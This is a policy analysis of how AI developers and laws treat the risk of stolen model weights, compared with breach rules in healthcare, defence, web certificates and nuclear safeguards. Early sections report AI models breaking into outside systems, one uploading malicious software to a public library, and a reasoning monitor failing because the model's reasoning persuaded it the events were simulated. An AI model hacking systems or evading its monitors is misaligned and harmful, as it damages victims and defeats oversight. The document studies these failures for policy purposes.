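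The direction of developers' corrections can indicate whether self-interest affects their security assessments, and in each of these cases the first account was the more reassuring one. Microsoft first said it knew the cause, then said it didn't. Fireworks AI's November notice was more serious than its October one. Anthropic raised its February rating and revised its count of break-ins from three to four. In July it described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, and said the models had believed they were in a simulation. It later decided that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, and that it should not have made such strong claims.

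Early self-assessments can understate the damage for reasons other than bias. Investigations take time, and the count of known incidents can only rise as people look harder. Anthropic blames the weakness of its July account on its wish to publish quickly, which is a respectable motive. It has also erred on the side of caution at least once. In August it raised its rating for the risk of its models acting harmfully on their own from very low to low, although it said its own arguments probably still supported very low. Whatever the cause, assessors should treat the damage reported in the first self-assessment after an incident as a minimum and expect more.

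Assessors have the strongest incentive to rate themselves well when money depends on the result. The US Department of Defense long relied on contractors to score their own compliance with its cybersecurity requirements, and a contractor that gave itself a poor score risked losing work. Under the newer Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), many contractors that handle sensitive information must pass a check by an outside assessor, while others still assess themselves. The change shows that the department, which had a great deal at stake, no longer wanted to rely on self-assessment in those cases, though it does not prove that the contractors' scores were wrong. An AI developer whose release date depends on its own security rating is under similar pressure to rate itself well.

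### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

When Anthropic disclosed the July break-ins, it said that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked them. Greg Casar, a US congressman, asked for the logs, but the company did not release them. Casar (2026) replied that its assurance was therefore "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate". He also complained that Anthropic had not fully answered his question about whether it could affirm that there had been only three incidents. The company found a fourth incident in August, but it is not clear whether it knew of it when it replied to him on 24 August.

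Anthropic later published tests of its claim. Its filters for hacking requests would have blocked all three original incidents, and another safeguard, which blocks dangerous actions by agents, would have stopped two. A new monitor that reads models' written reasoning after the fact would have missed the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the events as not real. So the original assurance was right about the main safeguard, but the test results are more useful because they also show what would have failed. Anthropic ran these tests itself, though it has since agreed to give METR wide access to run its own investigation.

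The August Risk Report gives outsiders less information about weight security. Anthropic lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It has redacted caveats to six of them and, according to ai.rud.is, does not identify which six. An assessor relying on the limits on outgoing data must therefore allow for a 60% chance that they have a redacted caveat. The caveats may be trivial, but they are presumably the part of the document most useful to a thief, and therefore the part an assessor most needs.

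Anthropic checked its own redactions in an unusual way, by giving a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asking whether the draft report misrepresented or left out anything important. The 24-minute review was favourable overall but included three criticisms, which Anthropic published and called fair. One was that the company had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave. A reviewer trained by the developer is hardly independent, as the model noted. Still, without the review, readers would not have known how important the redacted incident was.

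### What only the developer can know

Outsiders could not easily replace self-assessment, because the developer knows far more than they do. An inspector with a week on site would probably not have found the one setting that turned off Anthropic's filters. None of the victims Anthropic reached had noticed its models' intrusions, and they might never have learned of them without the company's search. An engineer who handles weights every day also knows better than any auditor how to steal them, as Greenblatt's remark about insiders implies. In 2026 Anthropic expanded the channels for staff to report breaches of its policy and added a way to ask informally whether something is a breach. What staff say through such channels is likely to be more informative than a signed company statement.

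Developers also have sound reasons for publishing less than they know. Habryka, though he doubted Anthropic's word, accepted that verifiable detail about defences can open up ways to attack them. Anthropic redacted the weaknesses of its internal monitoring partly to keep them out of future models' training data, since a model that had read about them might learn how to avoid the monitor. These reasons justify secrecy about how a defence works and where it is weak, but not about how many people the insider exclusion covers, which would help a thief very little and would have settled much of the argument with Habryka. Nor do they justify keeping details from an outside body that can hold them in confidence.

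Publishing failures can also make a developer look less safe than its rivals. Anthropic appears so often in the record of failures largely because it publishes them. Mowshowitz notes that the company did not have to disclose most of what is in the August report, and says he would have expected mistakes at least as bad. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Suppose two developers each have ten serious gaps. One looks hard, finds six, fixes them and publishes the list, while the other finds one and says nothing. A reader sees six failures from the first and none from the second, although the first has four gaps left and the second has at least nine.

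Presumed protection discourages developers from publishing their failures as well as from looking for a theft. Under presumed compromise, a list of faults that a developer found and fixed is evidence that it would notice others, but this evidence is limited. Anthropic was as open in February as in August, and in February it was wrong about a system it had not thought to examine.

A developer's self-assessment is most trustworthy when it goes against the developer's interest. In August Anthropic wrote that it could not stop sophisticated insiders, or states that use new and complex attacks, and that no leading developer could. Its admission about its own security is enough for an assessor to presume compromise by those attackers without further inquiry. The claim about other developers serves Anthropic's interest by making its shortfall look normal, so an assessor should rely on RAND and other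 outside evidence to judge it.

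## How other fields assign the burden

An AI developer knows more about its own security than anyone else does, and it has an interest in being judged secure. Hospitals, defence contractors, governments with nuclear material and the certificate authorities that vouch for websites are in much the same position. Each field has had to decide what to assume when nobody can be sure that something sensitive is still safe, and their rules differ a good deal.

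### Patient records

US hospitals, insurers and their suppliers must notify patients of a breach of their records. Under eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions*, part of the US government's online edition of federal regulations, any access, use or disclosure that the privacy rules do not permit "is presumed to be a breach" unless the organisation shows a "low probability" that the information has been compromised. This presumption resolves the hard cases, in which someone had improper access and nobody knows what came of it.

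The organisation has to make its case through a risk assessment that considers at least four factors: what the information was and how easily someone could identify the patients, who received it, whether that person actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has since reduced the risk. Suppose a clinic emails 200 appointment records to the wrong company, which cannot say whether anyone opened the file. That uncertainty counts against the clinic, so it must write to the patients unless the other factors outweigh it, as they might if the recipient was another medical firm that confirmed deleting the file.

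Until 2013, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.402 Definitions* (2010), an incident compromised the information only if it posed "a significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm" to the patient. The clinic could have decided that a stranger learning the date of an appointment posed no significant risk, and notified no one. Verrill, a law firm, thinks this test gave organisations more discretion than the regulators had intended. According to Healthcare Compliance Pros' *Determining breaches under HIPAA Omnibus*, the health department noted when it published the replacement that some organisations had set a much higher threshold than it intended.

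The new rule moved the burden of proof and also changed the question, from whether the patient would be harmed to whether the information had been compromised. The second change is relevant to model weights because Anthropic defended its wider insider exclusion partly by arguing that theft would add little to the dangers its standard addressed. That may have been right for the model in question, but it is the reasoning of the old harm test. An organisation that can decide in its own favour that a theft would do little harm never has to find out whether a theft was possible. The 2013 rule still lets organisations write their own risk assessments, but they no longer get the benefit of the doubt.

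Ransomware is a difficult case for the rule because criminals may encrypt a victim's files and sell back the key without ever copying anything. The health department's 2016 guidance treats encrypting a hospital's readable records as acquiring them, because the criminals have taken control of them. The hospital must therefore notify its patients unless it can show a low probability of compromise, for instance with evidence that the software sent no data out. An equivalent rule for weights would apply as soon as an intruder controlled a machine that held them, whether or not anyone saw a file leave. In the Fireworks AI case, it is unclear whether the intruders copied customers' incomplete models or only had access to them, so the company would have to presume the models were compromised unless it could show that this was unlikely.

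The health rule also has two exemptions that would suit AI developers. An organisation need not notify anyone if it believes in good faith that the recipient could not reasonably have kept the information. A developer whose hardware limits outgoing data could make the same argument about an intruder who had an hour's access to a file of several terabytes. The duty to notify also covers only "unsecured" information, so a hospital that loses a properly encrypted laptop has nothing to report. This exemption is narrower for model weights, because a model has to be decrypted to run, and an intruder on the machines that run it may find the weights in readable form.

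The comparison is weakest on what happens next. Under the presumption, the hospital sends patients a letter so they can watch for fraud, but it can stay open and keep treating people. Regulators could set a strict standard of proof because the consequences of failing to meet it are fairly mild.

### Classified papers

Companies that work on secret US government projects must account for the documents they hold. *DoD 5220.22M*, the Department of Defense manual that governed them from 2006, stated that material a company could not find within a reasonable time was "presumed to be lost until an investigation determines otherwise". The reporting section of the regulation that replaced it, eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*, omits that sentence but still requires contractors to open an inquiry immediately into any "presumed loss, compromise, or suspected compromise".

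A report of a security violation starts an inquiry, just as a missing document does. eCFR's *§ 117.3 Acronyms and Definitions* defines a security violation as a failure to follow the rules that "reasonably could result" in a loss or compromise. An unlocked safe is enough, even if every paper is still inside it. If the inquiry confirms even a suspected compromise, the contractor must promptly tell the government agency that supervises it. The final report must give specific reasons for concluding that a compromise did or did not occur, so it cannot simply state that the inquiry found nothing. The regulation sets no probability threshold for either conclusion.

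The presumption works because someone will notice a missing document. Under eCFR's *§ 117.15 Safeguarding classified information*, contractors must number each Top Secret item, keep receipts whenever one changes hands, count them all once a year, and have two people present when they destroy one. If the count comes up short, the contractor knows which document to look for. The count does not detect a spy who photographs a document and puts it back. Theft of model weights is always copying of this kind, so an annual inventory would not reveal it. The regulation also allows contractors to show that Top Secret files on an approved computer system do not need individual numbers.

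For thefts by computer, the government relies instead on forensic analysis. After a hacking incident, a cleared defence contractor must give Defense Department staff access to the equipment they need for the analysis, but only to determine what department information, if any, left the network. The department therefore doesn't have to depend on the account of the contractor, which has an interest in the answer, much as CMMC stopped some contractors from scoring their own compliance. The limit on access also protects the contractor from a wider search.

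A defence contractor holds secrets that belong to someone else, and the owner can demand reports and send in investigators as a condition of the contract. An AI developer that trains its own model owns the weights, so no one else has those rights over it unless a government has bought them or passed a law.

### Web certificates

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate, a digital document in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that a particular cryptographic key belongs to the site. The bank keeps the matching private key secret because anyone who stole it could convincingly imitate the site. The *Latest Baseline Requirements* of the CA/Browser Forum, a body of certificate authorities and browser makers, apply to every authority in the chain of trust.

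These rules are close to presumed protection. Under the section *Reasons for Revoking a Subscriber Certificate*, a certificate authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours if it "obtains evidence" that the site's private key has been compromised. Without such evidence, the site's owner does not have to prove that the key is secure.

The same list of reasons also covers keys that may not have been stolen. An authority must revoke a certificate once it learns of a "demonstrated or proven method" for easily working out the private key from the public one. Such a key is exposed in the sense that matters for weights, and the authority must respond exactly as it would to a stolen one. Exposure is therefore a reason for revocation under the certificate rules, but only after somebody has demonstrated it.

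Anybody can report a compromised key to a certificate authority. CA/Browser Forum (2018) adopted a ballot that required authorities to publish their contact point for reports in a standard place and answer each report within 24 hours. A further ballot, CA/Browser Forum (2024), clarified that the same channels are also for reporting compromised keys. According to Mozilla Bugzilla's *Let's Encrypt*, an entry in the Firefox maker's public bug tracker, an outsider reported several compromised keys to the authority Let's Encrypt on the morning of 5 April 2020. Each report linked to a list of the affected certificates and a signed attestation of the compromise. Let's Encrypt revoked the certificates the next morning, about 28 minutes past the deadline, and the outsider filed a public complaint about the delay.

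The outsider could win that argument because anyone can check whether a person holds a private key by asking them to sign a message and verifying the signature. Well-meaning strangers can also find leaked keys in places such as published code. If a foreign intelligence service steals model weights, it is unlikely that the service will prove it has them or that a stranger will find them. The service holds the only proof outside the developer and has strong reasons to keep it secret.

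The other reason the system can wait for evidence is that keys can be replaced. A site can generate a new key in moments, and the stolen key is of little use once browsers reject the old certificate. In practice, replacing certificates can be slow. Mozilla Bugzilla's *DigiCert* records that another authority, DigiCert, delayed a mass revocation because several major customers could not replace their certificates within 24 hours. The cause was a fault in DigiCert's checks on who controlled the websites, not a stolen key, but customers have to do the same work in either case. DigiCert (2025) now advises against using public certificates on any system that cannot tolerate prompt revocation.

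Certificate expiry dates limit the harm when a thief steals a private key and uses it so sparingly that nobody reports the theft. The 2014 flaw known as Heartbleed let attackers read private keys out of a server's memory, and Mozilla's *Revocation Is Important* cites it as one reason the ability to revoke certificates matters. It also explains that certificates issued from September 2020 could last no more than 398 days, which reduces the risk from an exposed key. The limit has come down further since. If a thief is equally likely to strike on any day of a 398-day certificate's life, the stolen key has about 199 days left on average, provided the owner changes the key at renewal. In effect, the owner treats every key as compromised about once a year, even without evidence of theft.

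Model weights do not expire, and releasing a better model does not affect a stolen copy of the old one. The closest equivalent to expiry is the release of an equally capable open model, which the developer does not control.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a country declares all its material and inspectors check the declaration. An additional protocol gives the inspectors more information and lets them visit more places. This allows the agency to reach two different conclusions, which it carefully distinguishes.

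The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can draw one of two conclusions about a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The narrower one is that declared material remained in peaceful activities, which means inspectors found no sign that the country had diverted what it told them about. The broader conclusion is that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, including any the country might have hidden. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 182 countries had comprehensive agreements that year and 137 of them also had additional protocols. The agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137, including Morocco for the first time. For 61 others it drew only the narrower conclusion. The other 45 countries had no additional protocol.

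The difference is access. In a 2026 statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU called additional protocols indispensable for credible assurance that a country has no undeclared material. It said the evaluation was still under way for 63 countries with both agreements. By contrast, some countries with very little nuclear material have an old type of protocol that suspends their duty to submit an initial report on it. The IAEA warns that this significantly affects its ability to draw any sound conclusion about them.

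The agency's assurances also go out of date. It aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month, so on 30 July 2025 IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that verification of its stock was overdue. Earlier that year, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) had described a comprehensive evaluation of all available information as essential for finding no indications of diversion. The head of the IAEA later said, without accusing Iran of building a bomb, that the agency could not give assurance that the country's programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped to resolve the open questions.

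A risk assessment of an AI model could separate its findings in the same way. "The developer has found no sign of theft" resembles the conclusion about declared material, and "the weights are protected against criminal syndicates" resembles the broader one. A developer's report often supports only the first, but readers tend to infer the second. An assessor could avoid much of this confusion, without accusing anyone, by writing the two findings separately and leaving the second blank when there isn't enough evidence for it.

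But nuclear material is easier to inspect than model weights, because inspectors can weigh uranium, seal a container and notice when some is missing. The IAEA checks whether a government is deceiving it, while an AI risk assessor mostly checks whether someone has stolen the developer's weights. An honest developer therefore has more reason to help than a dishonest government does.

### Iraq before 2003

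The IAEA can decline to draw a conclusion, but governments have to act, and Iraq is a warning about acting on a false presumption. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes and give up its weapons under international supervision. Iraq instead secretly destroyed many of them that year and kept poor records. When inspectors later compared what Iraq had made or imported with what they could confirm as destroyed, the figures did not match.

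In November 2002 the Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to make a full declaration, but the one it submitted still left weapons unaccounted for. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, cautioned in February 2003 that these weapons did not necessarily exist, though he could not exclude it. In March the head of the IAEA reported that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The American and British governments cited Iraq's failure to prove that it had disarmed, as well as intelligence that turned out to be wrong, and invaded that month. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It found some old, abandoned munitions but no stockpiles.

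Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had hidden a biological programme from inspectors until the mid-1990s, so it was reasonable to start by thinking it was probably hiding something. The mistake was letting this working assumption become a belief. Missing records were good evidence that Iraq had kept poor records or concealed something, but much weaker evidence that the weapons still existed. Similarly, if an AI lab loses a month of logs, that is better evidence of poor record-keeping or concealment than of compromise.

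Iraq was also asked for proof it could hardly have produced, because it had destroyed weapons in secret and kept few records. Inspectors could have judged much better whether Iraq was able to rebuild its programmes without their noticing. The equivalent question for AI is whether model weights are exposed, rather than whether they have been stolen.

How probable the weapons had to be also depended on what the presumption was used to justify. Continued inspections were a small burden compared with the danger of a hidden arsenal, so a moderate probability was enough to justify them. A war is a huge loss if the weapons do not exist, so by the threshold in "Which mistake costs more" it needed a far higher probability. A company that abandoned its safety work because a rival might have its model would be making the same mistake on a smaller scale.

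### What decides the rule

The next table sets the four working rules side by side.

| Field | What sets the rule off | Who must show what | Standard | Result if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Improper access, use or disclosure | The organisation, that the information is probably safe | "Low probability" of compromise | Notify patients |
| Classified papers | A missing item or a security violation | The contractor, what happened and why it thinks so | An investigation with specific reasons | The loss stands and the government knows of it |
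| Web certificates | Evidence of a stolen or breakable key | Whoever reports it, that the key is compromised | Evidence that the authority can check | The certificate stays valid |
| Nuclear safeguards | Nothing, since the checks are continuous | The country, by declaring its material and giving access | No signs of diversion, and for the broader conclusion no signs of hidden material | The agency withholds its assurance |

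The burden of proof falls mostly on whoever holds the evidence. A hospital knows what its email system did and a contractor knows who opened the safe, so each has to account for itself. Certificates are the exception, because a stranger with a leaked key has evidence as good as the owner's. By this reasoning, the developer should bear the burden for model weights, since it has the logs, network diagrams and staff. The reasoning fails for theft by the most capable attackers, because the developer may have no more evidence of it than anyone else. It still applies to the strength of the defences, which only the developer can open to inspection.

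Irreversible harm is another reason to presume compromise. Revoking a stolen key prevents most of the harm it could do, but a patient's diagnosis cannot be made secret again, so the health rule presumes compromise. Military secrets fall in between, because a government that learns of a loss can sometimes change its plans. Stolen weights are closer to the diagnosis, and arguably worse, because whoever holds them can train them to do more.

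The expense of replacing model weights is hardly a reason for a strict presumption, because the developer still has its own copy after a theft. The presumption should depend on whether a replacement makes the stolen copy worthless. Replacing a stolen key does this, but training a new model leaves the thief no worse off, however much it costs.

The remaining differences depend on how disruptive the response is. Rules that presume the worst generally require something modest, such as a letter, an inquiry or leaving a sentence out of a report. When the response can take a large customer's systems offline, as mass revocation can, the rules require evidence first. For model weights, the same reasoning sets a low bar for filtering the training data and a high one for cancelling a release.

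### The missing trigger

Three of the four rules apply only after a triggering event, which is the greatest difficulty in applying them to weights. Under the health rule, a hospital presumes a breach after an improper access, but it does not presume that strangers have read every record it holds, even though hospitals are often poorly defended. Citing this rule as a precedent for presuming that every closed model is compromised therefore extends it beyond what it covers.

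Developers could adopt similar triggers for presuming that model weights are exposed. An intruder on a machine that holds weights would be one, as with ransomware, and a month of missing logs would be another, as with a missing document. The most useful might be a proven method of exposing the weights, as in the certificate rule. If testers hired by the developer reached the weights, or an outsider showed that an ordinary account could reach them, the weights would count as exposed from that day until the developer had closed the route and checked who else had used it. The route by which data-labelling contractors reached Mythos Preview would have qualified if it had led to the weights.

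Triggers work only if someone notices them. Spies often spend months inside a network before anyone finds them, and a presumption that starts on the day of discovery doesn't cover those months. Triggered rules therefore work better against criminals than against intelligence services.

Only the nuclear system works without a trigger, and it depends on treaties, standing inspectors and decades of practice that AI lacks. Its most useful lesson may be that little usually happens when an assurance is missing. Dozens of countries go for years without the broader conclusion, and for most of them the evaluation continues while other governments urge them to sign or ratify a protocol.

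## What AI safety policies and laws now presume

Few AI safety policies or laws state a presumption about the security of model weights, but each has a default in practice, which applies when nobody can prove whether a developer's security would hold. A rule presumes protection if it lets the developer carry on as before in that situation, and presumes compromise if it requires the developer to act as though outsiders could take the weights.

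### Two kinds of doubt in one policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 until February 2026, included two questions about a notably more capable model. The first was whether the model had reached a capability threshold, such as being able to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The second was whether the company's safeguards were strong enough for a model that had reached one.

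Anthropic applied a rebuttable presumption of danger, with the burden of proof on the developer. It had to show that the model was well short of the capability threshold, and if it could not, it would "act as though" the model had crossed it. It accepted in a footnote that this might go on for a long time with models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

Anthropic also had to make a case that its security met the ASL-3 standard. It had to identify the likely attackers and their routes of attack, follow recognised security frameworks, plan independent audits and tests by outside experts, and document how it would protect weights on other companies' machines. It expected this to take roughly 5–10% of its employees. If it could not make the case, it would restrict release and further training. It could move the weights to an isolated network as an interim measure, and if no interim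 measure was good enough, it would delete them.

Anthropic bore the burden of proof on both a model's capabilities and its own security, but the consequences of failing were different. If the company could not settle what a model could do, it assumed the worse answer. If it could not show that its security was good enough, it promised to fix the security or delete the weights, but it did not assume that they had already been stolen. Deleting the weights prevents later thefts but does nothing about earlier ones. The policy required drills for security incidents involving weights, but it had no step for discovering that defences had been inadequate for, say, three months, during which a theft might have gone unnoticed.

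The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided both questions, then shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Leaving both decisions to the company was riskier for security than for capability, because outsiders cannot lawfully test whether a model's weights are easy to steal. Once a model is on sale, they can test what it does and embarrass a developer that underrated its capabilities.

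Anthropic's 2025 policy required testers to assume that someone might steal the weights, so they tested models without refusal training and with at least some basic further training. They also had to leave a margin for improvements a thief might make in the months after testing. An assessor who presumed compromise would want much the same tests. But Anthropic used the results to decide which security standard a model needed, and the policy did not estimate the harm if a model that met the standard leaked anyway.

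The 2025 policy did not claim protection against states that specifically targeted the company. It left them out because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This comes close to presuming compromise by those attackers and finding that the harm is small. The reasoning works if the state keeps the model to itself. In the running example, though, a foreign intelligence service might gain nothing from a model that helps novices and still pass it to someone who would benefit. A test of how much the model helps states would not measure that risk.

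### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore could not commit on its own to the industry-wide recommendations.

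The rewrite changed what the company had promised about state attackers. Under the 2025 policy, a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress required, at minimum, security that would stop state-level thieves. Since February, the company has recommended security of that strength, roughly RAND's SL4, to the industry. For such a model, the company itself promises to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections, run ambitious security research projects, log its AI development thoroughly, and publish progress reports with at least one outside reviewer.

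Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, think the change in baseline matters. They explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if competitors did not match them, while the new one starts lower and promises more only if others act too or Anthropic has a clear lead. They also note that Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. How firm that promise had been is disputed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise it, though it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself.

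A good argument for the new approach is that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could force an expensive upgrade or a pause. Williams and Freund think open recommendations are better than commitments that a company would not keep. The new approach is also close to Stein-Perlman's suggestion of admitting shortfalls. The drawback is that an unproven defence no longer has to delay a developer. If a developer cannot show that its security would stop a leading state, it can record this, explain why it is going ahead, and proceed.

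### What a "strong argument" has to cover

The industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, replace lists of security measures with a "strong argument" that a developer should make at each threshold. The argument should show that certain people will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the developer's products or by stealing its weights.

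| What the model can do | Whose use or theft the argument must cover | Security the company thinks likely to be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help novices make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Substitute for the scarce experts needed to design new ones | Threat actors, including well-resourced teams | Roughly SL4 |
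| Replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress | Any user or team, including those backed by top-tier states | Roughly SL4 |

This puts the burden of proof on the developer and requires more than a list of controls. It is also a test of harm, like the US health rule before 2013. A developer can pass it by showing that theft would be difficult or that it would do little harm. The second route is legitimate, since the harm from a theft depends on the model, but it lets a developer make a strong argument even when the weights are exposed.

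The last row is not quite consistent. RAND reserves SL5 for defending against leading states' top-priority operations. A model that could replace a company's researchers might be a top-priority target, so SL4 would not support an argument that covers every team backed by a top-tier state. The company's explanation is that the level depends on which attackers are not bound by an industry-wide safety regime. SL4 might be enough if every major power had joined such a regime, but none exists.

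Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether these arguments are good enough, but for now it judges its own. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether its best models had crossed the first threshold, and concluded that it met the recommended standard either way.

Its evidence about misuse by customers was fairly detailed. It described the filters, a bounty programme for people who found ways round them, and how long repairs had taken, which was longer than the company had hoped. Its case about theft was much thinner. The company believed that stealing the weights would be "very challenging for the majority of attackers", and listed its ten security controls, but gave no results from testers trying to take the weights.

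The February analysis also considered a thief who removes the model's safeguards and then spreads it. Anthropic thought this unlikely, because stealing the weights is hard and the thief would have to make the model generally available without the company noticing and shutting it down. Both reasons are weak for the attackers it had placed out of scope. Anthropic did not claim that stealing the weights would be hard for a state that targeted it, and a state could give a copy to one group without making the model generally available. Some of the company's reasoning on this point is redacted, so it may have a better answer that the public cannot see. It also acknowledged that a sophisticated thief might use further training to restore knowledge the company had deliberately kept out of the training data.

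### Who checks the argument

Version 3 requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the company's safeguards as well as its models. This helps assessors, who previously got a separate document for each new model and little about the company's defences as a whole. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still approve the report and decide whether its assessment is adequate.

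An outside review is required only if a report meets two conditions. It must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and it must be "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. Redacting caveats to six of ten security controls, as in the August report, might well meet the second condition, but redactions alone do not trigger a review. The terms of a review are good. The reviewer gets a copy with only legally required redactions, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and publishes its findings, including its opinion of the redactions.

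Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. The trust did not use that power for the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so next time. Since the July revision, the company must disclose every redaction, at least in general terms, but it no longer has to show the full report to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees. Those employees help check for excessive redaction, so a smaller group weakens that check, although a spy would also want a full account of the company's weaknesses.

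Each year, a third party also reviews whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic specifies that the review covers procedure, not outcomes, so a reviewer could confirm that the company published a report on time with the right signatures without assessing whether anyone could steal the model weights.

The August report again left out sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel techniques. According to ai.rud.is, the company expects theft to become more tempting as stricter customer checks and obstacles to distillation close other routes to its models' abilities. Hacking ability is not one of the report's four categories of risk, so no security requirement depends on it. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5 from general release after tests showed a large advance in hacking, and released Fable 5 more widely with stricter filters. The two models have identical weights,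 so anyone who stole Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5.

### Other developers' policies

Other leading developers also tie security to what a model can do, and also judge for themselves whether it is sufficient.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires stronger security controls for a model that reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or improving AI itself. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI has resolved doubts about capability much as Anthropic did. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The framework has no matching rule for doubts about whether the weights are safe.

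The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels directly. It recommends SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological weapons or hacking, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The framework is more informative than OpenAI's policy because a reader can look up which attackers each level should stop. But Google's internal governance bodies decide whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the response is adequate. The company also presents the levels as advice for the whole field, and its own adoption may depend on what others do. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite moved towards this position.

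Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 bases a model's security on how dangerous the model is, whether or not it is finished. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of the catastrophes the framework lists, Meta will not release it, and will limit access to a core research team with protections against theft. If the model would uniquely enable such a catastrophe, Meta will stop developing it and protect it as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Senior managers make these decisions. The commercial qualification matters most for models in this second group, which would do the most harm if stolen, because stopping development does not protect their existing weights.

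xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 has no capability trigger for security. The company stated that its security was already sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. That is a clear claim about a stated attacker class, which is more than OpenAI provided, but it came without the evidence that an outsider would need to check it.

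Under all four companies' policies, the developer in the running example could release its model if its own leaders were satisfied. None of the policies requires the company to assess what would happen if its leaders were wrong about security.

### Two attempts to score the companies

Two studies from 2025 compared companies systematically. Both scored what companies had published, so neither measured how hard the weights would be to steal.

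*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed scoring guide to assess public evidence that 16 companies had kept eight commitments they made to the US government in 2023. The average score was around half across all the commitments, but only 17% for model weight security, on which 11 of the 16 companies scored 0%.

A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would score badly here. The group also included firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, whose models are unlikely to be a foreign state's first target. The score therefore shows that companies gave outsiders much less evidence about weight security than about their other promises, not that their security was poor. An assessor who presumes protection can ignore that gap, but one who presumes compromise would find that most companies had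 given little evidence that their weights were secure.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs this process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practices from all twelve policies would have scored 52%.

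Companies generally failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate. This makes it difficult to set a standard of proof for security, because a company that has not decided how much risk it accepts cannot say how sure it needs to be that its defences hold. Phrases such as "strong argument" and "highly protected" take the place of a number. But a number can give false precision, since a company could score well on this criterion by publishing a tolerance it had no means of checking.

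### What the laws require

Williams and Freund note that company policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the regulations in Europe, California and New York. Legislators could ask developers to describe their security, justify it, or prove that it works, but none of the laws requires proof.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe the developer's approach to securing unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation.

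A developer complies with the law by publishing a security plan and carrying it out, even if the plan would not stop a competent criminal. If nobody can tell whether the developer's security is good enough, the law requires nothing more, so the default is presumed protection. The law also bans misleading statements, so a developer that claimed it could stop attacks by leading states would be taking a legal risk. But the ban rewards vagueness, because it is harder to show that a vague statement is false.

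New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that version, a regulator might have argued that poorly guarded weights made a release unreasonable. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. From January 2027, large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline matters little for stolen weights, because a theft that causes no harm probably does not count as an incident in New York, California or Illinois.

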